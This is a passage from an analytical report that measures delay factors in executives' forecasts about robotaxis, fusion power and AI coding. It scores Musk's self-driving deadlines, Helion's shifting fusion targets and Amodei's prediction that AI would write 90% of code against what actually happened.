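| January 2026 | Robotaxis "very, very widespread" in the United States | End of 2026 | 0.9 | Deadline not yet passed |

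Musk didn't say how to test "better than human", so the factors for 2021 to 2023 are based on counting the claim as true only once a car needs no supervising driver. If Tesla's driverless taxis in Austin counted as fulfilling the December 2015 prediction, its factor would be 5.0.

Musk's first two predictions set fairly distant deadlines. From the end of 2015, his deadlines moved steadily later and were never more than two years away. In the ten years between December 2015 and January 2026, the deadline moved nine years, from December 2017 to December 2026. If he had been converging on the right answer, the deadline would have moved less and less. Much of the remaining variation in how far ahead he predicted comes from the month in which he spoke, since "this year" means eleven months in January and five in July.

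The claims also became narrower. In 2016 Musk talked about any customer's car crossing a continent by itself, but by 2025 he was talking about a taxi service in certain cities. The repeated delays therefore understate how far the forecasts fell short.

Every year from 2015 to 2024, Musk said that owners' cars would drive themselves within about two years, and he was wrong each time (the table leaves out similar statements from 2017 and 2018). Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction for short records, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count. This gives a probability of 11/12, or 0.92, that Musk says "within two years" when it is false. Even if he were certain to say it when it was true, the likelihood ratio would be at most 1 / 0.92, or 1.09, so each repetition should barely change a listener's estimate. The figure is only approximate because the ten years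 are not independent trials, but no reasonable adjustment would make the ratio large.

Musk's more specific promises deserve more weight. In January 2025 he said that Tesla would start a paid service in Austin that June with nobody in the cars. The service opened on schedule, but with an employee in the passenger seat. The first rides without one came in January 2026, a delay factor of about 2.4.

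#### The coast-to-coast drive and the million robotaxis

In October 2016, Musk promised that a Tesla would drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 "without the need for a single touch", including charging. In February 2018, he told investors that Tesla could have made the trip, but only with special code for the route that would have been no use to customers. He thought a proper version was three to six months away. A reader's comment on CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk’s Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered* suggests that a Tesla made the crossing about nine years after the promise, but people plugged it in along the way and a person supervised from the driver's seat, making it a Level 2 drive.

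The 2019 claim depended on a software update. Tesla had sold hundreds of thousands of cars that Musk said already had the necessary hardware, and the update was to turn them into taxis that their owners could rent out. He acknowledged that regulators would not approve this everywhere, but said it would happen "next year for sure". In letters to California's regulator, Tesla described the same software far more modestly. Tesla's robotaxi fleet had a little over 1,300 vehicles in December 2026, according to the crowd-sourced count in Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. That is about one for every 770 that Musk had predicted for 2020. In November 2025, shareholders approved a pay package for Musk that includes a million robotaxis in operation as one of its targets.

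### Waymo and Tesla in late 2026

Driverless cars are now in commercial use, so anyone who concluded from these failures that they were a fantasy would also have forecast badly. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, carries paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat in 15 American cities (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). It gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before, and over 400,000 a week by February 2026. In California alone, it gave about 357,000 a week in September, according to the regulator's data in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

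Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It estimates that average human drivers would have had about 58 crashes causing serious injury or death over the same distance on the same kinds of street. Waymo's cars had about three, or 95% fewer. They also had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury. These are the company's own comparisons, and its human benchmarks leave out motorways. Drivers fail to report many crashes to the police, and Waymo corrects for this only in the figure for all injuries, so the serious-injury comparison may slightly understate its cars' advantage.

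Independent researchers at IIHS reviewed the 2021 to 2024 federal crash reports by hand, removed duplicates and trivial scrapes, and kept crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as the company's figure. The advantage was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo did 4% worse than human drivers.

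Tesla has a smaller driverless service that is growing quickly. It started in Austin with 10 to 12 cars, and progress was slow. Bonk's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026) reported that the Austin fleet appeared to be running fully autonomously only in August 2026. By early November, IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026) listed seven cities where Tesla offered rides without a safety monitor, all in Texas and Florida. Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* added San Antonio to the list later that month. Tesla's taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area still have human drivers supervising them. The two-seat Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, carries passengers in Austin and Dallas, and Tesla has announced a Miami launch for 10 December.

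In October Musk wrote that the race with Waymo "was never a real contest". He was replying to a chart showing that Tesla had driven 438,000 miles in Austin in one week without a monitor aboard, compared with a weekly average of about 406,000 for Waymo. But *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) notes that the Waymo figure came from the spring and covered only Austin. Nationally, Waymo averaged 3.9 million driverless miles a week in that quarter, seven times Tesla's best week of 558,000.

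On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles without saying whether they included supervised ones. James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, had reported a million unsupervised miles on 3 September. Even if Tesla had matched its best week in every week until mid-October, it would then have needed to average about 840,000 miles a week, 50% more than its October record, to reach 10 million unsupervised miles. That is possible for a fleet growing this fast. However, 10 million miles would be too few to settle much about safety, because at the human rate in Waymo's comparison they would produce only about two serious-injury crashes.

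None of this applies to the cars that Tesla's customers drive. Tesla sells them Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software, which can handle many whole journeys but is a Level 2 system, so the owner has to stay alert and is still the driver. According to Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, Tesla has said that private buyers may receive a Cybercab before the end of 2026, but they would not be able to use it. Musk's most repeated prediction, that an owner's car will drive itself while the owner sleeps, therefore remains unfulfilled.

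### The executives who were cautious

Some people with the same inside knowledge made much better predictions. In March 2016, a year after the remark about his son, Urmson told an audience in Texas that newspaper estimates for self-driving cars ranged from three to thirty years away and that "it's a bit of both". He expected the cars to come first to places with good weather and easy roads. Phoenix, which is dry and has wide, straight streets, got the first public service four and a half years later, and much of the United States still has none.

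Gill Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, said in January 2017 that the car and computer industries were "not even close" to Level 5. That is still a fair description nearly ten years later. Bryan Salesky, the head of Argo, wrote the same year that people who expected self-driving cars to be everywhere within a few years were "not well connected to the state of the art". At the time, Ford, Argo's main backer, was still promising a high-volume service for 2021.

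John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in November 2018 that self-driving cars wouldn't be widespread for decades and that "autonomy always will have some constraints". He doubted that the industry would ever reach Level 5. Waymo was a month from launching its first commercial service, so he had good commercial reason to sound bolder. Krafcik was right about the technology's limits, but he badly overestimated how fast his own company would grow. In March 2018, Waymo had announced an order for up to 20,000 Jaguars, enough for about a million trips a day by 2022. In February 2026, it was providing 400,000 rides a week, or about 57,000 a day.

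Pessimistic statements could also mislead. In 2022 Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who helped start Google's project, told *Bloomberg Businessweek* that it would be hard to find another industry that had invested so much in research and "delivered so little". He guessed that robotaxi and robotruck companies' combined revenue was close to zero. That was roughly true at the time, but it was a poor guide to the next three years, in which Waymo grew from a small experiment to millions of paid rides.

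### Capability, geography, cost and regulation

Ghosn and Musk made the clearest mistakes about capability, since both expected ordinary buyers to have cars that needed no supervision. A taxi company can map a city, choose the roads, inspect every vehicle and send help when one gets stuck, whereas a private owner might drive anywhere, including in snow with dirty cameras. Even Waymo's cars have limits, and these change. Waymo stopped using motorways for more than two months in 2026, and in the third quarter its remote staff had to assist its Californian cars about four times per hundred rides, according to Hubbard.

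Brin's prediction about "ordinary people" could be met by serving the residents of one suburb, and on that reading it came true three years late. Musk's promise to reach half the population required much wider coverage. When his deadline passed at the end of 2025, Tesla was serving only the Austin area and, with human drivers, the Bay Area, which together hold about 3% of Americans. A year later, the metropolitan areas around its eight cities in Texas and Florida held about a tenth of the population, and its cars covered only parts of them. Companies are now adding territory piece by piece. In October 2026, Waymo announced nearly 250 extra square miles across five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*) and opened its service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*).

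Zimmer's forecast failed mostly because of cost and scale. For most Lyft rides to be driverless, self-driving cars had to exist and cost less than a human driver with a used car, which they may still not do. The Alphabet division that contains Waymo, along with other businesses, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, Hong reported. In California, 47.9% of the miles that Waymo's cars drove that quarter had no passenger aboard. Rapid expansion presumably explains some of the losses and empty miles, and investors who valued Waymo at $126 billion in February evidently think the losses will end.

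Executives are quickest to blame regulation for delays, and in some places it has held companies back. California did not approve Waymo's expansion to Sacramento and San Diego until August 2026, and its rules are why Tesla's Bay Area taxis have drivers. In October 2023 the state suspended Cruise's permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and the business never recovered. But regulation cannot explain most of Tesla's delay. A 2017 Texas law let companies run cars with nobody inside, without a special permit, if the cars were insured and could obey traffic laws. Tesla first carried passengers there without a safety monitor more than eight years later.

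## Has fusion power always been thirty years away?

According to an old joke, fusion power is always thirty years away, though some people say twenty or fifty. Self-driving taxis arrived late, but no fusion machine has yet supplied electricity to a grid, so most delay factors for fusion are still lower bounds.

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually forms of hydrogen, inside a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their nuclei. An executive who promises a "working fusion reactor" could mean any of four milestones that people often confuse: fusion gain, net electricity, power to a grid, and a commercial plant. Fusion gain means that the reactions release more energy than the heating puts into the fuel. In December 2022, ten years after its own target date, the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, got 3.15 megajoules from a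 fuel pellet by firing 2.05 megajoules of laser light at it. Net electricity means that the whole machine generates more electricity than it uses, and the experiment was nowhere near this because the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. Power to a grid requires a machine that can generate net electricity repeatedly and export the surplus. A commercial plant must also sell its electricity for more than it costs to make.

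### Forty years of expected dates

Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, tested the joke that fusion is always thirty years away by collecting statements about its arrival from 45 texts published between 1985 and 2022. They fitted a curve to the expected waits for first power. The last column below gives the expected year of first power, calculated by adding each wait to the year in which it applied.

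| Year | Expected wait for first power | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 years | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 years | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 years | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 years | 2040 |

Takeda and colleagues concluded that progress is accelerating and that the joke about fusion always being thirty years away is wrong. But the implied dates for fusion power slipped by 29 years between 1992 and 2012. They then stayed the same for a decade, as the dates in a sound forecast should.

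The statistics are weaker than the conclusion suggests. When Takeda and colleagues fitted straight lines instead of curves, neither trend was statistically significant. The p-value was 0.17 for commercial plants and 0.21 for first power; the latter means that chance alone would produce a slope at least that steep about a fifth of the time. The expected wait shortened by 2.5 years per decade for first power and by 4.3 for commercial plants, according to the article's table and one sentence of its text, though the sentence before that swaps the two figures.

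The curves fit better, with p-values of 0.017 and 0.004. But for first power, only one of the 23 data points comes from before 2000, a 1989 paper that put fusion 10 or 20 years away, so there is almost no evidence that scientists were more hopeful around 1990. Without that paper, a straight line through the other 22 points falls by about 5.7 years per decade, with a p-value of about 0.02. The predicted wait probably did get shorter after 2000, at least in these texts, but the expected date still slipped by more than four years per decade.

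Some of the entries the study counted as forecasts are also questionable. About a dozen just repeat the joke, including 11 of the 26 data points for commercial plants. The study recorded one of these, a 2011 book written to dispel the notion that fusion is always fifty years away, as a forecast of fifty years. Another entry, counted as a forecast of first power, is about a plasma that sustains its own reactions, a much earlier milestone. One 2005 article appears twice in the commercial data, once as 50 years and once as 70.

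Takeda and colleagues defend including the jokes on the grounds that a writer chooses which number to repeat. This argument has some merit, since the usual number in their list fell from fifty years in the 2000s to thirty by 2018. But that measures mood, and most of the speakers were scientists and journalists rather than executives. The best evidence for the joke, also in their list, is a popular book in which Garry McCracken and Peter Stott predicted fusion electricity on the grid "within 30 years" in 2005 and used the same words in the 2012 edition.

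### Forecasts that depended on money

Fusion researchers often reply that the early forecasts assumed funding that never came. In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration published a programme plan that gave a different date for a demonstration plant at each level of spending. The plant would run in 1990 with as much funding as researchers could use effectively, in 1993 or 1998 under two less expensive programmes, and in 2005 under a modest one. If the budget stayed flat, a practical plant might never be built.

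In 1980 Congress passed a law that called for a demonstration fusion plant around the end of the century, but it did not supply the money. By the late 1990s the annual budget for magnetic fusion, adjusted for inflation, was about a third of what it had been in the early 1980s. A forecast of 1998 that depended on funding isn't false if Congress didn't provide the required funding, so critics are unfair to count these dates as failures.

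The reply doesn't show that the forecasts would have come true with full funding. Governments paid for some large machines, and these also fell short. Princeton's Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor, which began operating in 1982, was supposed to release as much fusion power as its heaters put in, but it never exceeded about 30%. ITER, an international reactor under construction in France, has received many billions of euros. In 2006 its members expected to start experiments in 2016. Their 2024 schedule put the start of research in 2034, which would be a delay factor of 2.8 if they keep to it.

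### Helion and the next three years

Helion Energy, whose best-known backer is Sam Altman of OpenAI, has promised fusion power by an earlier date than almost all its rivals. Its machines fire two rings of plasma at each other and squeeze them with magnets. The plasma then pushes back against the magnetic field, which drives a current in the surrounding coils, so the machine needs no steam turbine.

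Most of that current is electricity that the machine itself put in. Polaris, Helion's seventh prototype, stores about 50 megajoules for each pulse. If it recovers 95% of this, fusion has to supply more than the lost 2.5 megajoules before the machine produces any net electricity. If it recovers 85%, fusion has to supply more than 7.5 megajoules. Helion's *Frequently Asked Questions* reported in May 2025 that early machines had recovered over 95%, but without plasma inside. The company had released no results for recovery with plasma.

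In 2014 Helion's chief executive, David Kirtley, said that the company could build a reactor that broke even on energy in three years, according to the blog of its investor Y Combinator. Anderson (2025), in a sceptical profile of Helion, reprints a Reddit user's list of later targets, mostly taken from a technology blog. They include a 50-megawatt pilot plant by 2019 and a target, set in 2018, of breaking even in less than three years. The list is second-hand evidence, but the next target comes from the company. In November 2021, Helion announced in its *Newsroom* that it had raised $500 million and was aiming to demonstrate net electricity in 2024. Between 2014 and 2021, the deadline moved from 2017 to 2024, so it was still three years away.

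Helion could fairly cite limited funding in defense of its 2014 forecast, because Y Combinator and another investor were putting in only $1.5 million at the time. That defense does not work for the 2024 target, which Helion announced along with the money to pursue it.

Polaris did not start operating until the end of 2024. In July 2025 a spokesperson told S&P Global that Helion expected to "demonstrate electricity this year", without the word "net". Helion's *Converting fusion energy into electricity* explains that the company dropped the term because it was unclear and did not fit the prototype's commercial purpose. Polaris now only has to make fusion energy and convert some of it into electricity. A pulse that lost 2.5 megajoules and got back 0.1 from fusion would meet this goal but miss the old one by a wide margin. By early December 2026 Helion had not announced meeting either goal.

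Helion did announce a real advance in February 2026. Polaris had become the first privately funded machine to fuse deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, and had heated plasma to 150 million degrees Celsius. In the press release, Helion (2026) quoted Ryan McBride, a plasma physicist at the University of Michigan, who had reviewed diagnostic data and saw evidence for both results. The industry usually treats 100 million degrees as the minimum for a commercial machine, but the deuterium and helium-3 fuel that Helion eventually wants to use needs about 200 million. Temperature alone doesn't establish energy gain, because a hot plasma can lose its energy before enough nuclei fuse. Helion did not report in the release how much energy the reactions had produced.

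### The Microsoft contract

In May 2023 Microsoft agreed to buy electricity from Helion's first power plant, later named Orion. The plant was to come online by 2028 and reach at least 50 megawatts after a one-year ramp-up. According to the MIT Climate Portal, nuclear experts immediately doubted the date, mainly because Helion would not say whether it had ever got more energy out of its process than it put in.

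| When | Helion's position on Orion |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Online by 2028, with at least 50 megawatts a year later |
| July 2025 | "On track" to deliver electricity to Microsoft by 2028 |
| February 2026 | "On schedule" for first electricity to the grid in 2028 |
| Summer 2026 | "In no universe" will the plant reach 50 megawatts in 2028 |
| September 2026 | "Initial operations" in 2028 |
| November 2026 | Full power by the end of 2030 |

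Kirtley made the February statement to Blum (2026), in *Sam Altman’s fusion startup Helion Energy hits 150 million degree plasma temperature*, and added that the date was aggressive and would be hard to meet. Helion had not yet begun assembling Orion's reactor. Jackie Siebens, the company's public affairs director, made the summer remark at a conference in Boston. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, reported in September both her remark and that Helion had removed from its website the prediction that Orion would begin producing electricity by 2028. The 2030 date comes from Heatmap News' *What the CEO of America’s Second-Richest Fusion Company Wants* (2026), which followed an interview with Kirtley.

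Helion's target for full power has slipped by about a year, which is less than Siebens's remark suggests. The company had planned a ramp-up year from the start, and about a year after the deal a Helion manager said that full power would come in 2029, as Commercial Fusion reported. Helion caused some of the confusion because it still referred to delivering at least 50 megawatts by 2028 in its June 2026 funding announcement, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

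The change to the 2028 promise matters more. Helion used to say that Orion would produce electricity that year. It now promises "initial operations", which it has not defined. Siebens said that the contract requires the plant at least to "be connected to the grid and begin operations" by the end of 2028. A plant can be connected to the grid and only draw power from it, and Neuhauser could not establish whether the requirement includes supplying any electricity. Microsoft declined to comment.

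The contract includes financial penalties if Helion fails to deliver, according to Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline*, but neither company has published their size or form. A promise backed by a penalty is usually better evidence than an interview, but without those details an outsider can't tell how much Helion would lose, or whether a plant that was connected but produced no power would trigger the penalty. When construction began in July 2025, Microsoft's chief sustainability officer cautiously described the path to commercial fusion as "still unfolding" (Behr and Marshall, 2025).

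Some of the strongest doubts about Helion come from people who know its method well. John Slough, a co-founder who has since split with the company, told Scientific American that plasmas slammed together so fast become unstable and would lose their magnetic field before enough fusion took place. Kirtley answered that Slough's models are dated and that the pulses are too short for many instabilities to grow. Karl Lackner of Germany's Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics and his colleagues dispute the assumption that the nuclei can stay much hotter than the electrons around them. Helion replies that the nuclei only have to stay hotter for the length of a pulse. The French physicist Timothée Nicolas told Neuhauser that the company's assumptions seem "wrong by orders of magnitude", though he placed himself at the pessimistic end of opinion on fusion companies.

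Outsiders can't settle these disputes because Helion publishes very little data on plasma performance, though investors have seen enough to value the company at $15.5 billion. A forecaster would learn far more from a measurement of how much electricity Polaris puts in and gets back with plasma present than from another statement about 2028.

### Lockheed Martin, TAE and Commonwealth Fusion Systems

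Other companies have also missed dates, by varying amounts.

| Speaker | Claim | Deadline | What happened | Delay factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Kirtley, Helion, 2014 | Energy break-even in three years | 2017 | Helion has not reported it | At least 4.1 |
| Thomas McGuire, Lockheed Martin, October 2014 | A prototype compact reactor in five years | October 2019 | Lockheed ended the project without building one | At least 2.4 |
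| Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2018 | SPARC, a test reactor, running by 2025 | End of 2025 | The company now expects to start it in 2027 | 1.1 to 1.3 if it does |
| Michl Binderbauer, TAE Technologies, January 2019 | Commercial fusion within five years | January 2024 | TAE now aims for first power in the early 2030s | At least 1.6 |
| Helion, November 2021 | Net electricity from Polaris | End of 2024 | Helion has changed the goal | At least 1.6 |
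| Helion, July 2025 | Electricity from Polaris | End of 2025 | Helion has not reported it | At least 3.2 |

Lockheed's announcement attracted attention because the company is a large, established defence contractor with no obvious need to impress venture capitalists, but that did not make its forecast more reliable. McGuire, who led the project, described a 100-megawatt reactor small enough to fit on a truck and expected it to be ready for use within ten years. The team built small experiments, but later versions of the design were far too heavy for any truck.

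When Binderbauer made his prediction, he explicitly rejected the idea that fusion was decades away. TAE had been working on fusion for about twenty years by then, so inexperience doesn't explain the error. When the company agreed to merge with Trump Media in December 2025, it planned to start building a 50-megawatt plant in 2026.

Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which grew out of MIT, has the best record of the four so far, though its hardest tests are still to come. It uses a tokamak, the doughnut-shaped magnetic design that physicists have studied most, with stronger magnets as the main novelty. Its demonstration tokamak, SPARC, is meant to show fusion gain and will not supply electricity. In 2018 the company's chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, spoke of putting fusion power on the grid within 15 years, or by 2033. According to Blum, the company still expects ARC, its first power plant, to come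 online in the early 2030s, even though SPARC is running about two years late. That delay leaves less time to learn from SPARC before finishing ARC.

Independent opinion has moved closer to the companies' timelines. Troy Carter, who directs fusion research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, led a 2021 report for the US Department of Energy that set 2040 as the target for a first pilot plant. He told Scientific American that he now thinks one is feasible in the 2030s, but that no company can build it alone.

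## How have AI company leaders' predictions since 2023 turned out?

Leaders of AI companies often predict what will happen within a year or two, whereas a fusion founder's prediction may take decades to test. Many of the deadlines AI leaders have set since 2023 have already passed, but their predictions are still hard to score because they rarely say what would count as success. Dario Amodei's prediction about computer code is the best-documented example.

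### Ninety percent of which code?

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. On 10 March 2025, he told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that he thought AI would be writing 90% of code "in three to six months". In twelve months, he said, "we may be in a world" where it was writing "essentially all of the code" (Council transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

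The first prediction was therefore due by 10 September 2025 and the second in March 2026. The second was much weaker, since Amodei said only that it "may" happen, but the press soon dropped the qualification. Three days later, *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) included a photo caption stating that AI "will" be writing all code within a year. Amodei had also said that programmers would still need to decide what a program should do, how it should fit with other code and whether its design was secure, so he was not predicting that they would be out of work that year.

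He did not say whose code he meant or how to count it. The delay factors below run from the day he spoke and use the six-month end of his range.

| Reading of "90% of the code" | What happened | Delay factor |
|---|---|---|
| All code everywhere | Far below 90% at the deadline. It may have got there during 2026, but nobody has measured it | At least 2.0 |
| Lines merged at Anthropic | About 50% in October 2025 and over 80% in May 2026 | Probably 2.3 or more |
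| Any useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that run once | Probably reached 90% between October 2025 and January 2026 | 1.2 to 1.8 |
| Some teams at Anthropic | Reached 90% by October 2025 at the latest | 1.2 or less |

The prediction had clearly failed across the industry by September 2025. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development is nowhere* reviewed the public figures after six months. Google had put its share of AI-written code at just over a quarter in late 2024, and Microsoft's chief executive had guessed 20% to 30% in April 2025. The share had not risen much by the following winter. Lenz's *What percentage of code is written by AI in 2026?* cites an analysis of 4.2 million developers that found AI wrote 26.9% of production code between November 2025 and February 2026, up from 22% in the previous quarter.

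These figures leave out a lot of new code. *Claim Chowder* (2026), a post on the technology blog Daring Fireball, was meant to ridicule Amodei's prediction on its anniversary. It instead concluded that AI may well have been writing over 90% of all new lines by 13 March 2026, because people were using it to make programs that nobody would otherwise have written.

Activity on GitHub, the website where most programmers store their work, gives this some support. Programmers made about one billion commits (saved batches of changes) there in 2025, or 19 million a week. By mid-2026 the rate was 275 million a week. If people still made 19 million a week themselves and AI made the rest, AI's share would be 93%. This estimate is rough because commits vary in size and many of the new ones may belong to hobby projects. Amodei could be right about new code overall but still wrong about the code that businesses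 run on.

#### Redwood's estimate

*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research a little over seven months after the prediction, is the best account of Anthropic's own code at the time. It estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the lines that Anthropic merged, meaning added to the shared code that colleagues use or customers receive. A minority of teams had reached about 90%. Including scripts that are run once and thrown away, the company-wide share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%.

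Redwood defined its count to include work that Anthropic's employees sometimes did or might have done, and to exclude code that models produce during their own training. But it had no access to a measurement and based its estimates partly on private conversations with Anthropic staff.

Anthropic's later figures are consistent with the 50%. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, reports that Claude's share of merged code was in the low single digits before February 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. The second figure is conservative, because Anthropic's records miss some of Claude's lines and the remainder includes files that other software generated automatically. The true share may have been 90% by then.

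Redwood also forecast that a reasonable version of the prediction would come true between December 2025 and June 2026, 9 to 15 months after Amodei made it. This forecast was much better than his. The share of useful code probably passed 90% near the start of that period or shortly before it, and the share of merged lines was close to 90% near the end. But Redwood had the advantage of making its forecast seven months after Amodei made his.

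Amodei's error was not enormous. Redwood interpreted "three to six months" as about a 65% chance of success within six months, which leaves a 35% chance of failure. A forecaster who gave failure a 70% chance would have scored one bit better, since each bit represents a doubling of the probability given to what actually happened. Redwood's author had expected the prediction to fail and guessed that he would have beaten Amodei by a little over one bit.

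#### "Absolutely true"

Redwood was more troubled by how Amodei described the result. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code, a range too wide to show whether his prediction had come true. The next month he told Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was true "on many teams", but not uniformly. Journalists reported the first answer, and Redwood found no clear correction.

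Redwood concluded that people should not put much trust in Amodei's offhand remarks, even about simple facts inside his own company, unless something more precise backs them up. It still trusted the specific figures Anthropic published in system cards, the technical documents released with new models.

In January 2026, Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, wrote that AI produced "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson put the company-wide figure between 70% and 90%. Cherny had written none of his own code for more than two months, so he was probably describing his own experience accurately, but it wasn't typical of the company.

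Amodei gave a more careful verdict in early 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said that the prediction had come true "at least at some places" but was "a very weak criterion". He then listed harder milestones: AI writing all the lines, doing 90% of an engineer's whole job (including testing and writing memos), doing all of today's job, and finally reducing the demand for engineers by 90%. He thought people had mistaken his original prediction for the last of these. That is a fair complaint, but most of his critics in 2025 were counting lines of code, as he had.

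#### The rival forecast

The day after Amodei spoke, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said at the South by Southwest festival that the figure would be "more like 20-30%". He argued that for every simple job where automated programming made sense, there was a complicated one where it didn't.

Krishna gave no date, and Google had already passed 25%, so he was in effect predicting that little would change. That was roughly correct for production code across the industry for a year, and in September 2025 his prediction was much closer than Amodei's. But it failed quickly as a claim about what AI could do. Within 14 months, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged by Anthropic's engineers, who do some of the most complicated programming there is.

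### What the extra code did for output

A company's engineers do not become ten times as productive when AI writes 90% of their code. Patel reminded Amodei that compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, already write all the code that computers run. Redwood guessed that a 90% share would make Anthropic's engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code.

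Anthropic's figures help explain how that could happen. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If engineers had kept writing as much code themselves as in 2024 and Claude had written the rest, Claude's share would be seven eighths, or 87.5%, without replacing any human work.

Anthropic acknowledged that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March 2026 it surveyed 130 of its research staff, and the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. The company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, since earlier research had found that programmers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

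Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, followed individual employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Outside programming, sales staff closed more deals and the company processed more contracts. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), the study compared 192 engineers who had adopted AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, with 74 who hadn't. The adopters added much more code, and colleagues deleted or reversed the agents' code no more often than human code. However, the engineers were not assigned at random, so those with the most to gain may have adopted agents first.

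Checking the agents' work now limits how much of it Anthropic can use. Agents in interactive sessions spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person to respond. The share of employees' work spent managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. Redwood's guess of less than a twofold gain now looks too low for Anthropic's staff, though all the evidence against it comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the answer.

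### Other claims that have come due

Only some of the other well-known predictions have had an outside judge.

| Speaker | Claim | Deadline | Result by December 2026 | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI "smarter than any single human" | End of 2025 | Missed | Two outside scorecards |
| Musk, 2025 | AI smarter than any human at anything, "next year for sure" | End of 2026 | Not met, with less than four weeks left | No agreed judge |
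| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta, January 2025 | A coding agent as able as "a good mid-level engineer" | End of 2025 | Probably a few months late | Nobody has tested it directly |
| Zuckerberg, 2025 | AI writes most of the code for Meta's coding-agent projects within 12 to 18 months | Late 2026 | Happened at Anthropic, unsettled at Meta | Nobody outside Meta |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, 2025 | AI agents join the workforce | End of 2025 | Missed | An outside scorecard |
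| Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, 2025 | World-class AI mathematicians within a year | 2026 | Came true by October 2026 | Mathematicians and proof-checking software |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated AI research intern | September 2026 | Declared met | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, late 2025 | AI makes "very small discoveries" | 2026 | Exceeded | Mathematicians and proof-checking software |

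Musk, who also runs the AI company xAI, has handled his predictions about superintelligence much as he handled those about self-driving cars. When his first deadline approached, he set a new one for a year later and sounded more certain about it. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review on an internet forum, called the first prediction "mostly false" because AI was already far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. Neither prediction has an agreed test. But OpenAI does not expect a system that can set its own research questions until 2028, so at least one leading company evidently thinks people are still better at something important.

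Zuckerberg told investors in January 2025 that a coding agent matching a decent mid-level engineer would arrive that year. Anthropic's records of its own tools suggest that it arrived slightly later. In May 2026 Claude Code succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it, up from about 26% in November 2025. Many employees also thought that Claude's code was still worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 but about as good by mid-2026. If the agent arrived in May 2026, the delay factor is about 1.4. The success rates are imperfect evidence because another copy of Claude judged which tasks had succeeded.

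Zuckerberg's second forecast was about how Meta would build particular products, so a figure from Anthropic can't confirm or refute it. But Claude was already writing about half of Anthropic's merged code in October 2025, before even the 12-month end of his range, which shows that the capability was available in time.

#### The research intern

On a livestream at the end of October 2025, Altman said OpenAI aimed to have an "intern-level research assistant" by September 2026, followed by a true AI researcher in 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). The Information noted that the dates were unusually specific and attributed them to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

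In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal by its own metrics. Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI's definition of the intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction". OpenAI also reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This ratio measures the agents' effort, which could be high even if they found nothing useful.

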